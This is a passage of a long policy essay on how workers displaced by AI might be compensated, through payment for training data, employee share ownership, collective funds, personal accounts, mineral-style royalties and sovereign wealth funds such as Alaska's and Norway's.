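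Wang and colleagues tested the method on the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One test ranked about 320,000 training documents by how much they had contributed to the model's handling of newly written texts. A Wikipedia article on a similar topic ranked about 140th on average, but below 20,000th under a method that only compares words. A writer may therefore deserve credit for output that shares little wording with her work. However, about 16 percent of the documents had negative scores, meaning that they made the model worse, and their writers would owe money under a strict contribution rule.

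The developer also has to choose the test questions before training starts. A handler who specialised in flood damage would score badly if the questions were all about car accidents.

### Are the estimates good enough to pay one person?

The estimates can be quite accurate for small models and small amounts of data. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, trained models on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. For GPT-2, the best estimates ranked the passages much as retraining did, with a correlation of 0.845, where 1 is a perfect match. The largest model in this test had 7 billion parameters.

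Liu and colleagues also ran their software on a model with 110 billion parameters, but for that model they measured only speed and memory use. Using four advanced chips, the software scored about seven 512-token passages a second against four questions. A leading model's training set could plausibly contain ten trillion tokens, which would take about 90 years to score at that speed. A large company could shorten that by using thousands of chips, but it couldn't afford to check many of the scores by retraining the model.

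Accuracy can also fall sharply when many documents contain the same information. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. A standard method called TRAK identified the right document about 90 percent of the time when each fact appeared in only one, but found less than 10 percent of the right documents when each fact appeared in 50. Changing the calculation made several methods much more accurate, but Yu and colleagues still urge caution in using such scores for credit or copyright. Claims files are likely to cause the same problem because they record the same kinds of decision thousands of times.

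Setting payments is harder than ranking contributors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, retrained a music model 22 times, leaving out one artist's catalogue each time, and compared the results with scores from two attribution methods. The methods ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. Some artists had a positive score under one method and a negative one under the other.

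Zhang and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing between a royalty and a fixed fee:

Royalty rate = *I* / α

Here *I* measures how well an artist's score tracks her true contribution, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect match, and α measures how much she dislikes an unpredictable income. For a typical artist in the experiment, *I* was about 0.05. If α is 2, her royalty would be about 2.4 percent of the revenue the method attributed to her, and the rest of her pay would be a fixed fee. At most one of the 22 artists had a score precise enough for royalties to work better than a flat fee.

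An AI company could also lower the payments without breaking any rules. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary further training could cut authors' share of the money by 62.5 percent under one attribution method and 16.7 percent under another. The model still wrote in the authors' styles, though it became worse at predicting their text. The company didn't need to know which method the auditor would use, but the experiment used a very small model. Outside checks would require access to the training data, and *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that relatively little can be done without developers' cooperation.

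The scores from these methods are too imprecise to justify paying one handler $2,600 and another $2,400, so an official could defend a flat payment to all forty handlers whose files trained the claims system.

### Learning from the best agents

Records of employees' work can improve a system that then changes their jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during chats with customers. The assistant had learned from earlier chats, especially those of the best agents.

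Agents with the assistant solved 14 percent more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most skilled gained little. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The researchers concluded that the system had probably spread the best agents' methods to everyone else.

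The company didn't pay the best agents for what the system had learned from them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether workers should be compensated for such data. The recording musicians who rebelled against their union's fund complained of something similar.

The assistant didn't displace these agents, and they became less likely to quit. But a company whose staff are 14 percent more productive can handle the same number of chats with 88 agents instead of 100. If it dismissed the 12 weakest, they would be people whose chats had contributed little to the system's training. The best agents would keep their jobs and also receive most of a data dividend based on contribution.

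Some employers now record their staff to train AI. In April 2026, Reuters reported that Meta was installing software on US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, so that its AI agents could learn how people use computers. Meta was also planning to lay off about a tenth of its workforce. *Wired* had reported in January that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from their past and current jobs. A contractor can earn money this way, but colleagues who helped produce the same documents may never find out that they were uploaded.

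### When payment leads to more displacement

Paying for data can cause people to lose sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* models a website, such as a stock-photo library, that sells two creators' work alongside images from an AI system trained on their work. One creator's work is better than the other's, and customers prefer different styles. Each creator has costs to cover and withdraws her data if she leaves.

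If the site pays nothing for data, the creators earn money only from sales. The AI would be worse without the weaker creator's data, so the site keeps the price of creators' work low enough for her to sell just enough to stay. If the site instead has to share its AI revenue with creators who agree to training, the weaker creator will stay for her share even if she sells nothing. The site no longer has to protect her sales, so it raises the price of creators' work, and more customers buy from the AI.

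The table applies the model's formulas to 1,000 customers, using the values from one of the paper's illustrations, converted to dollars.

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI images | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $516 | $7,631 |
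| Stronger creator's income | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Site's profit | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Customers' benefit beyond what they pay | $6,209 | $281 |

The AI's quality and price are the same in both columns. When the site pays for data, the weaker creator loses all her sales but earns almost 15 times as much. Customers lose most of their benefit. The site makes less profit, so in this example it would pay for data only if the law required it. If creators' costs were high enough, the site would choose to pay for data, because keeping creators through sales would cost it more. If the site pays for data, the stronger creator's sales also fall to zero as the AI improves, while both creators' income from data keeps rising.

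The site in this example splits the creators' share of AI revenue equally. If it instead paid each creator according to how much her work improved the AI, prices and sales would stay the same, but the weaker creator's income would fall to $5,550 and the stronger creator would receive the difference. When the weaker creator's work barely improves the AI, her share may no longer cover her costs.

The result assumes that the AI can't attract paying customers without the creators' data, that the site charges one price for both creators' work, and that customers can easily get what they want from the AI. If prompting it takes enough effort, the weaker creator makes sales again. The most important assumption is that creators can withdraw their data. A site with permanent rights to old work has less reason to protect creators' sales, whether or not it pays for data. The claims firm is in this position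 because it keeps the handlers' files after they leave. Those files never protected the handlers' jobs, so paying the handlers for them would be unlikely to lead to job losses.

### Who supplied data and who lost work

In the model, the payments reach the displaced creator because she also supplied the data. Outside the model, the people who supplied data and the people who lost work can be quite different groups. *Comprehensive social safety nets required to combat AI upheaval*, published by the economic policy think tank OMFIF, says there is "no obvious reason" why having data in a training set should be correlated with losing a job.

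The gap widens when a supplier sells its system to other firms. Suppose the supplier trains the claims system on the forty handlers' files, then licenses it to 50 firms for $200,000 a year each. Each firm dismisses ten handlers, so 500 people lose their jobs. If the supplier pays 5 percent of its $10 million revenue to the people who wrote the files, each of the forty gets $12,500 a year. Only ten of the forty are among the 500. The other 490 get nothing, because the supplier didn't train the system on their files.

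Firms are now hiring young people less often. A data dividend would pay these young people less than it would pay older workers, because they have had little time to write claims files, answer customers or publish books.

The overlap is probably greatest among freelance writers and illustrators, since many of them published work online that AI systems trained on before competing with them. The 5 percent fall in such freelancers' earnings on Upwork comes to $2,000 a year for someone who made $40,000. A one-off payment of $2,500 from a HarperCollins deal would cover that loss for 15 months. However, the deal pays book authors, and many freelancers write advertisements and product descriptions, and the client often owns the rights to those.

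A fund could partly correct this mismatch by collecting the money from suppliers of data-trained systems and paying it to everyone in the occupation who lost work. Each of the 500 displaced handlers would then receive $1,000 a year from the supplier's $500,000, while the thirty others whose files trained the system would get nothing.

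## Could displaced workers hold shares in the firms that automate?

Displaced workers could hold shares in the firms that automate if they had earned them before losing their jobs, or if the law required firms to issue shares to them. A share entitles its holder to part of a firm's profits for as long as there are any, so nobody has to measure a machine's output each year. But the share's value depends on how well one firm does, which may have little to do with how much a worker lost.

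Most plans follow one of four designs:

| Design | Who qualifies | Who pays | Can the worker sell? | When her claim ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares earned at work | Employees of firms that offer them | The firm, usually from its income | Usually only when she leaves | When the firm buys her out |
| Shares granted on dismissal | People whose work AI took over | The firm's other shareholders, whose stakes shrink | Yes, if she can find a buyer | When she sells or the firm fails |
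| Collective workers' fund | Employees as a group | Firms, in shares or taxes | No | When she leaves the group or the fund closes |
| Personal investment account | Anyone with an account, including the self-employed | The worker, often with help from her employer or the state | Yes, within limits on withdrawals | When she has spent the money |

In the United States, workers most often earn shares through an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a type of retirement plan. *What We Know from Recent Research* (Blasi and Kruse, 2025) explains that a company typically sets one up to buy out a retiring owner. The company borrows the money and credits shares to its employees as it repays the loan from its income. When a worker leaves, she receives the market value of her shares. A dismissed handler would therefore give up her shares just as the AI system began to save money. Her payout might include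 the savings that an appraiser expected, but not later growth that nobody foresaw.

### Owning the machine that replaces you

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman made the best-known case for worker ownership in 2015, in *Who owns the robots rules the world*. He asked readers to imagine a machine that could do their job and earn what they earn. A worker who owned the machine that replaced her would keep her income and gain free time. If somebody else owned it, she would have to look for work at lower pay while the owner collected her old earnings. The machine is the same in both cases, so Freeman concluded that its effect on her depends mainly on who owns it.

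Freeman doubted that unions or governments could achieve the same result. Unions have become weak in most rich countries, and tight budgets and ageing populations limit what governments can redistribute. He wanted workers to get a substantial part of their income from capital, and he thought stakes in their own employers had the greatest potential because firms that offer them perform better on average.

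Real stakes are far smaller than the one in his thought experiment. Blasi and Kruse put the average ESOP holding at private companies at $164,000 per employee. At a 4 percent return, that would pay $6,560 a year, about a ninth of a claims handler's $60,000 salary. She would need $1.5 million to replace the whole salary. At most listed companies with ESOPs, employees hold an average of only $18,000 in their employer's stock and property.

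Shares in a worker's own employer may also be the wrong shares to hold. In another of Freeman's examples, a university replaces a mathematics lecturer with an online video. She benefits directly only if she has rights over the technology or shares in the firm that made the video. The handlers could face the same problem if the AI supplier raised its licence fee from $200,000 to $550,000. The claims firm would still save $50,000 a year by using the system, but most of the gain would go to the supplier's shareholders.

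Freeman (2018), in *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work*, argued that workers also need stakes in business more broadly, through pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* makes a narrower proposal, which would require some federally supported AI ventures to give their workers equity. That would help the people who build an automated claims system, but not the claims handlers it replaces.

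### Pay and job security at employee-owned firms

Employee-owners seem to lose their jobs less often than other workers, although some of the evidence is weak. Blasi and Kruse report that in a national survey, none of the ESOP employees had been laid off in the past year, compared with 6 percent of other employees. But anyone an ESOP company had permanently laid off would probably no longer count as an ESOP employee. NCEO, a group that promotes employee ownership, reports in *New Study Shows ESOP Companies Have Lower Turnover Rates* that ESOP companies laid off or discharged 7 percent of their staff in a year, compared with 15 percent nationally. The national average, however, includes industries with very high turnover.

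A book Kruse co-wrote on two earlier recessions found that companies with employee stock ownership had half as many layoffs as others, according to Business Wire. But firms that chose employee ownership may have differed from the rest in other ways.

ESOP shares seem to come on top of normal pay. In *Do ESOPs Substitute for Cash Compensation?*, Mazewski (2024) used a survey that followed Americans over 50 from 2008 to 2020 and estimated that ESOP members earned 5 to 20 percent more in wages than comparable workers. The size and statistical significance of the gap varied with the method, and ESOPs made up only 1.3 percent of the retirement plans respondents reported.

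The newest evidence on productivity comes from Kurtulus, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity*. They used US Census records on about 44,000 manufacturing sites and adjusted for management practices, equipment, union status and other differences. They estimate that adopting an ESOP between 2010 and 2015 raised a site's output per hour by 5.6 to 6.7 percent. According to NCEO's *Research on federal datasets finds employee ownership companies more productive*, about 600 sites adopted one, and the increase is the total change, not an annual one.

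Employee-owners don't seem to resist machines either. In American Compass' *Don't rage against the machines, own them*, Jack Moriarty, who supports employee ownership, describes a 2024 study of US factories in which employee-owned firms were more likely than others to adopt robots. Adoption was associated with increased hiring at both types of firm.

*Does employee ownership improve performance?*, a review of more than 100 studies, finds that employee ownership generally goes with better pay, job stability and firm survival, but that causation is hard to establish. None of this evidence concerns people who kept their shares after a machine replaced them.

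### Shares as redundancy pay

In *The world needs AI-furlough to save middle classes*, Kaminska (2026) proposes a law requiring firms that replace workers with AI to issue those workers long-term, dividend-paying shares when they are dismissed. The amount would depend on each worker's salary and the productivity gains from replacing her. She could keep the shares and live off the dividends, or sell them to pay for retraining.

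The firm would pay the workers in new shares, which would dilute its existing owners' stakes. Suppose the claims firm makes a yearly profit of $600,000 before the switch and $1 million after, and investors value it at ten times its profit. The AI system would then have raised the firm's value from $6 million to $10 million. Kaminska doesn't say how large the grants should be. If each of the ten handlers got shares worth a year's salary, together they would own 6 percent of the firm. The old owners' stake would be worth $9.4 million, still much more than the original $6 million.

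If the firm paid out all its profit, each handler would receive $6,000 a year. The average handler has lost $28,500 a year, so the ten would need 28.5 percent of the firm to make up for their losses. Even then, the old owners would be $1.15 million better off than before the switch.

The strongest advantage of equity over a payment based on measured output is that the official has to set the size of the grant only once. If an upgrade later doubled the firm's profit, the handlers' dividends would double too, whereas a replaced worker's Shapley share stayed at $50 when the machine's output doubled.

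Kaminska argues that dilution costs owners little if AI makes the firm more valuable. But suppose rival firms buy the same system and competition forces the claims firm's fee income down by $400,000. Its profit falls back to $600,000 and its value to $6 million. The old owners have lost $360,000 through dilution, although they may have had to automate to stay in business. Each handler's shares are now worth $36,000.

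Kaminska also hopes the rule would discourage firms from automating just to shrink their payrolls. A grant of a year's salary probably wouldn't stop the claims firm, because its original saving of $40,000 a year per handler would cover the cost in 18 months. As with a tax on dismissals, the firm could also avoid the grants by not replacing staff who leave.

Shares in a small private company are also hard to sell. Its owners could pay themselves higher salaries and leave little profit for dividends, so the handlers would need a legal right to sell their shares back at an independently appraised price.

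Contractors could qualify under Kaminska's plan if AI replaced their work inside a firm. She thinks truly self-employed people will gain from AI directly, although many freelancers have already lost income to it. Government departments don't issue shares, so she suggests linking public employees' support to improvements in the service and perhaps to their years of work.

### Two equal workers

Ana and Beth are equally good claims handlers at rival firms, and each earns $60,000. Ana's firm buys an AI system, dismisses its ten handlers and gives each of them $60,000 in shares. It then cuts its fees and wins so many new clients that the shares double in value. Beth's firm keeps its ten handlers and buys no AI. It loses its clients to Ana's firm and closes two years later.

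Both women find new jobs at $45,000, so each has lost $15,000 a year. AI caused both losses, but only Ana has shares, which are worth $120,000. Beth has none because her firm never replaced her with AI, and shares in her bankrupt firm would be worthless anyway. Beth's case may be common, since the French factories that bought robots grew while their competitors cut jobs.

If Beth had earned shares at work, she would have lost her job and those savings at the same time. This is the usual objection to employee ownership. Moriarty replies that workers don't normally buy ESOP shares with their own money and often have a separate, diversified retirement plan. That limits how much Beth can lose, but she would still have no compensation when she needs it.

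Ana's shares work more like insurance. As AI gets better at settling claims, she will find it harder to return to her old occupation, but her shares may rise in value. Beth would have needed shares in Ana's firm or in the AI supplier to get the same protection.

A pooled fund could treat Ana and Beth equally. If Ana's firm had put its $600,000 of shares into a fund for all twenty handlers who lost their jobs, Ana and Beth would each have had $30,000, and later $60,000. A fund that held shares from many firms could also survive the failure of any one of them.

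### Sweden's wage-earner funds

*From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* (Westerberg, 2022) describes Sweden as the only Western country to have set up collective, worker-controlled ownership funds. Rudolf Meidner, chief economist of the Swedish trade union confederation, designed the original plan, which the confederation endorsed in 1976. Under the Swedish pay system, firms gave similar pay rises regardless of how profitable they were, so workers at the most profitable firms held back their demands, which left extra profit for the owners. Meidner wanted to compensate workers as a group for this restraint and to transfer control of industry to them.

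Firms above a minimum size, either 50 or 100 employees, would have issued new shares worth 10 to 20 percent of their annual profit to union-controlled funds. Suppose a firm's profit is 10 percent of its market value, and it gives the funds a fifth of that profit in shares every year. The other shareholders keep 98 percent of their stake each year, so the funds own more than half the firm after 35 years. If its profit is 15 percent of its market value, this takes 23 years. New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* gives a similar range of 20 to 35 years.

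Leading Social Democrats thought the plan too radical, and business groups campaigned hard against it. In October 1983 at least 75,000 people marched in protest. The law adopted that year dropped the transfer of shares. Instead, five regional funds bought shares at market prices with money from a payroll charge of 0.2 percent and a 20 percent tax on profits above 500,000 kronor. No fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company, and the funds would receive no new money after 1990.

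By the end of 1991 the funds held 20.1 billion kronor. About three quarters was in listed shares, mostly in large companies, and 4 percent was in unlisted firms. The funds together owned 2.6 percent of the Stockholm stock exchange. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, found that the funds had generally met their financial goals but had given workers little influence over companies. By Westerberg's figures, which include the fall in share prices in 1990 and 1991, the funds fell slightly short of their targets.

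A centre-right government that came to power in 1991 closed the wage-earner funds because it saw them as an attempt to socialise business. It gave the money to research foundations and venture-capital funds, partly so that the Social Democrats couldn't bring the wage-earner funds back. The companies that had paid the most tax became major owners of the venture-capital funds. Workers had no individual shares to sell or defend in court.

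Two later plans would have paid dividends to workers. In 2018 the British Labour Party proposed collective funds for firms with more than 250 employees. In 2019 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that each large US company issue shares every year until a workers' fund owned 20 percent of it. Both plans were for employees, so a dismissed handler would presumably have lost her dividends. Kaiser Steel's bonuses likewise went to people who still worked there.

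### Savings in the worker's own name

Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues propose personal accounts that workers could take from job to job. People would save and invest while they worked, then use the money during long unemployment. Saving could be voluntary or compulsory, and employers might match contributions or governments might subsidise those of low earners. Someone who found a new job might have to pay in more for a while to refill the account.

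Where people already have large savings, a government could let them withdraw part, such as a third, but only after announcing a serious and prolonged rise in unemployment. The proposal would also cover self-employed people, who have little or no unemployment insurance in some countries.

Ana and Beth would get equal treatment, because an account doesn't depend on whether the employer survives or why the job disappeared. Suppose each had saved 3 percent of her salary, or $1,800 a year, with an equal match from the government, and the investments had earned 5 percent a year. After ten years, each would have about $45,000, enough to cover a $15,000 pay cut for three years or replace a $60,000 salary for nine months. A handler hired a month before the switch would have $300.

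Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues don't estimate how much hardship the accounts would prevent or how large they would become. They simulate the public cost of unemployment and of a basic income. For example, if AI raised Australia's unemployment rate by 12.5 percentage points, annual economic growth would have to be about 0.25 percentage points higher to generate enough tax to pay for the extra benefits.

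Poor households need savings most but have little money to set aside. In the OECD's mostly rich member countries, the poorest 40 percent of households own 3 percent of household wealth on average. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues warn that compulsory saving could hurt low earners, and prefer to subsidise them. Without a subsidy or an employer's contribution, the handlers would pay for their own protection and the owners of the AI system would contribute nothing.

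### Workers who never had an employer

In ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, Delilah Rothenberg of the non-profit Predistribution Initiative describes a pooled plan for ride-hailing drivers. Companies that run driverless cars would pay part of each fare into a trust governed by drivers, as a condition of their operating permits. At the 15 percent rate she mentions, a $20 fare would put $3 into the trust. The trust would divide the money among current income for drivers, shares in the platforms, and diversified investment accounts.

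The plan would include informal workers, and no driver would depend entirely on the success of one company. It would still need rules on how much someone must have driven to qualify. A city can demand the payments because driverless cars need its streets, but it lacks that leverage over companies that use software to settle claims.

Young people remain hard to include. ESOPs usually allocate shares by salary and length of service, and Kaminska's grants would go to people who already had jobs. A graduate whom the claims firm would have hired gets nothing under either. A fund could include her by paying everyone her age, or everyone in the country, but then it would no longer be a fund for displaced workers.

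## What do mineral royalties and sovereign funds show?

An oil royalty gives a person a lasting share of what somebody else's machine produces. As long as a well pumps, its operator pays the owner of the oil a fixed fraction of the sales, although the owner does no work and need not have lost a job. The royalty belongs to a named person, who can sell it or leave it to her children, whereas the coal and container royalties that unions won went to whoever met the rules of a fund. Governments own minerals too, and some save the income in funds for the whole population, so nobody has to work out individual shares.

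### How an oil royalty reaches its owner

In the United States, private individuals can own the oil beneath a piece of land. Ferrell, Lashmet and Rumley (2016) describe this ownership as a bundle of five rights. The owner may extract the minerals herself, lease them to a company, collect a bonus when the company signs, collect rent until it drills, and collect a royalty once it produces. She can also split the bundle, for example by giving one child the power to sign leases and another the royalties.

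Deeds in the county's records establish who owns the minerals, a meter measures the oil, and its sale sets the price. Finding the right deed can be "extremely difficult and expensive", because a previous owner may have sold the land decades ago and kept the minerals. But an official who asks what the claims firm would have done without its AI system has no such document to find, because the firm did use the system.

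Suppose a woman in North Dakota owns the oil under 200 acres, and her lease entitles her to a royalty of one eighth. The company combines her land with her neighbours' into a 640-acre unit, drills one well and sells 10,000 barrels at $70 each, for $700,000. The University of North Dakota School of Law gives the formula for her share:

Share of revenue = (her acres ÷ acres in the unit) × royalty rate = 200/640 × 1/8 = 3.90625%

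The company owes her $27,343.75. If she had inherited the oil jointly with her brother, each of them would get half of that.

The royalty comes out of revenue, before the company subtracts its costs, so she gets paid even if the well loses money. She and the company settled on one eighth by bargaining, so the rate doesn't measure what she or her land contributed. At 20 percent, also a common rate, she would get $43,750 from the same oil. She could bargain because she owned something the company needed. The claims handlers are in a weaker position because the firm owns the files they wrote.

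### Sharing one reservoir

Oil moves through porous rock towards a well, so nobody can tell which plot each barrel came from. Under an old Texas rule, landowners could keep any oil that came up on their land, even if some had flowed in from next door. Neighbours therefore raced to drill more wells than were needed to drain the reservoir. Pooling lets one well serve several plots, but the owners then need a rule for dividing what it produces.

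Under the Texas Natural Resources Code (1977), each plot in a compulsory pool gets a share in proportion to its surface area. The Texas General Land Office (2026) uses the same rule in a sample agreement for state land. If half the oil in the 640-acre unit lay beneath the woman's 200 acres, her land would still get only 31.25 percent of production. The state's regulator can choose another formula if it finds that acreage doesn't give each plot a fair share, but an owner who didn't agree to the pool must get at least her acreage share.

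The choice of formula can greatly change how much each plot receives. In *Halbouty v. Railroad Commission*, producers challenged a formula that divided a third of the Port Acres gas field's permitted production equally among the wells and the rest by acreage. Suppose a field had nine wells on 320-acre plots and a tenth on a one-acre plot. Under this formula, the one-acre plot would get about 3.4 percent of the gas, nearly a hundred times its share of the land. The Texas Supreme Court struck the formula down in 1962.

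Pooling is a convention, like the refinery's method of splitting the cost of crude between petrol and diesel. But the owners in a pool already have titles to their plots, so the formula only has to set their shares.

### The Osage headrights

Individual claims can pass to people far removed from those who first held them. When Congress divided the Osage reservation in Oklahoma into private plots in 1906, the tribe kept all the minerals beneath it in common. The income went in equal shares to the 2,229 people on a tribal roll, so nobody had to measure how much oil lay under each family's land. Each share, called a headright, passed to its holder's heirs, and children born after July 1907 did not get new ones.

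By the mid-1920s a headright paid about $13,000 a year, many times an ordinary American wage. The government put many Osages' money under the control of white guardians, some of whom stole it. An outsider who married an Osage could inherit a headright, and some people killed to get one. William Hale, a cattleman whose nephew was married to an Osage woman named Mollie Burkhart, had members of her family murdered so that their headrights would pass to her household. Federal investigators counted about two dozen suspicious deaths among the Osage in those years, and historians suspect there were many more.

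In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage people from inheriting most headrights but let them keep those they already had. Churches, universities and other non-Osage owners still hold about a quarter of headrights, while most citizens of the Osage Nation have none.

If handlers could sell or bequeath a share of automated output, it would also pass to other people, even without any crime. After fifty years, the payments might go to investors and grandchildren, while handlers who had lost their jobs in the meantime got nothing. A share that ended when the handler died would avoid this, but it would no longer last as long as the machine.

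### Cobell v. Salazar

Paying individuals their share also requires someone to keep accounts. From 1887 the US government divided many other reservations into plots, which it held in trust for individual Native Americans. It leased the land for grazing, logging and drilling, collected the money, and was supposed to pass it on. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, who had been treasurer of the Blackfeet tribe, sued on behalf of about 300,000 account holders because the government could not tell them what their land had earned. Officials had lost or destroyed many of the records.

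Inheritance made the accounts harder to keep. In 1987 the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot that earned $1,080 a year and had 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents each. Keeping track of the owners cost the government about $17,560 a year, sixteen times what the land earned.

In 2008 a judge found that a full accounting was impossible with the money Congress was willing to spend. The account holders asked for $47 billion, and the judge awarded them about $456 million, which an appeals court overturned. The two sides settled for $3.4 billion, and Congress approved the settlement in 2010. About $1.5 billion went to account holders and $1.9 billion to a programme that bought small fractions of land. Everyone who had been entitled to an accounting got $1,000, whatever the missing records might have shown. Many also received a second payment, which depended partly on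 the income recorded in their accounts.

These owners had legal titles and measurable products, yet much of the settlement was a flat payment because their trustee had not kept the books. A fund that promised each displaced handler a separate share of many AI systems for decades would need far better records than most firms keep on former staff.

### Alaska's equal dividend

Alaska does not keep such accounts. The state owned the land at Prudhoe Bay where companies discovered oil in the 1960s, and in 1976 its voters created a fund to save part of the oil income. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties must go into the fund's principal, and a later law raised this to 50 percent for leases issued after 1979. The state can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. On 30 April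 2026 the fund was worth $89.3 billion.

Alaska first tried to pay people according to their past contributions. A 1980 law gave adults $50 for each year they had lived in the state since 1959, so a newcomer would get $50 and someone who had been there since statehood would get $1,050. The state argued that residents had made contributions "of various kinds, both tangible and intangible". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), holding that rewarding citizens for past contributions was not a legitimate reason to pay them different amounts. The Court asked what would stop a state from setting university fees by length of residence if it could reward past contributions.

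The opinion also quoted a state legislator who pointed out that newcomers built the oil pipeline. Years of residence were therefore a poor measure of the contribution the law was meant to reward. The ruling doesn't prevent a company from paying people for their data, or a state from helping people who have lost jobs. But a state fund that paid long-standing residents more because they had helped build the economy behind AI would face the same objection.

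Alaska switched to equal payments in 1982, and children now receive them too. Under the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Eligibility Requirements* for 2024, applicants needed to have lived in the state for the whole previous year and to intend to stay. The rules excluded some people with criminal convictions. Applicants do not have to show any connection with the oil industry.

Sabbatini (2026) reports in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* that more than 600,000 people were due to receive the 2026 dividend of $1,200. That included an extra $200, which the state could afford because oil prices had been higher than it predicted. The basic $1,000 was the same as the 2025 dividend, which was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

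An equal right to a dividend does not guarantee any particular amount. Fortune (2025) reported that an older formula would have paid about $3,800 in 2025, almost four times what people got. After a governor vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, the Alaska Supreme Court (2017) ruled that the fund's income is subject to the normal budget process, including the veto. Dividends therefore compete with schools and roads for state money.

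Alaska may withdraw up to 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years, or $4 billion for the current financial year. The basic dividend uses about 15 percent of that, and most of the rest pays for public services. An Alaskan who wants a larger dividend has to persuade the legislature, whereas someone with a private oil lease could sue a company that paid only a quarter of the royalty it owed.

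### Did the dividend stop people working?

Many people worry that a payment to everyone would lead some to work less. Nearly all Alaskans get the dividend, so researchers can't compare those who receive it with neighbours who don't. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) instead compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights to match Alaska on employment, age, sex, education and industry from 1977 to 1981, before the payments began. For the employment rate, the best match was a mix of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

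From 1982 to 2014, the share of Alaskans with jobs averaged only 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic state. To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, Jones and Marinescu repeated the calculation 1,836 times for states and years in which no dividend had begun. About 94 percent of these trials gave a larger gap. But the estimate is not very precise, and is consistent with anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 3.3.

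The share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent, and the increase was largest among married women. Some people may have cut their hours, while others who had not been working may have taken part-time jobs.

Jones and Marinescu think spending explains why employment didn't fall. Earlier research on lottery winners suggests that extra income of this size would reduce the employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spend much of the dividend locally, and estimates from other places suggest this would raise employment by about a point. Consistent with this, employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere. The average family received about $3,900 a year, so the study can't show what people would do if a dividend replaced most of a salary.

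### Norway pays into the budget

Norway saves its oil income but pays no dividend to individual citizens. The government collects petroleum taxes, income from its own stakes in oil fields and dividends from the oil company Equinor, and puts this money into the Government Pension Fund Global. The fund, worth about $2 trillion, invests only abroad. Each year the government transfers money from it to the national budget, and a guideline limits these transfers over time to the fund's expected real return, about 3 percent a year.

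A displaced Norwegian worker gets nothing directly from the fund, but may still receive more than an equal dividend would provide. The budget pays for unemployment benefit, which normally replaces 62.4 percent of previous earnings up to a ceiling. A claims handler who had earned the equivalent of $60,000 would get about $37,400 a year for up to two years, and would not have to prove that automation caused her job loss. Alaska also has unemployment insurance, but its dividend would pay her the same $1,200 whether or not she had work.

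### Three proposals for AI funds

The argument for Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act comes from Alaska. The bill would charge AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales a one-time tax, payable in shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The government would own half of each company. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by two people who also wrote an academic article on taxing AI companies in equity, argues for giving the public a voice inside the companies as well.

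*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion and that the fund could pay out 5 percent a year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. Paying everyone $1,000 would leave $10 billion a year for health care, education and housing, which the bill would also support.

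OpenAI has also proposed a public fund. Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, describes it as a national fund that AI companies would help to start and that would own a share of the whole AI economy. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, once favoured regular cash payments but now argues that these "will not be enough" and that people should own a stake. Osmonbekov reports that Altman met Sanders in June 2026 and agreed that the public should have a stake.

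Sam Altman has suggested giving 5 percent of OpenAI to a US sovereign wealth fund, according to the British magazine Prospect. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion. A yearly payout of 5 percent of the stake's value would be $2.5 billion, or about $7 per American.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) suggests a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private value. He points out that 315 data-centre projects in Britain have applied for electricity grid connections, and that companies such as Microsoft have been offered dates as late as 2033. If the government offered a company a connection three years sooner in return for 2 percent of its shares, it would be selling access to something it controls, like the woman in North Dakota, and the company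 could refuse.

| Proposal | Source of assets | Who benefits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half the shares of large AI companies, through a one-time tax | All Americans, through equal dividends and public services | Not passed; Republican control of Congress makes passage unlikely |
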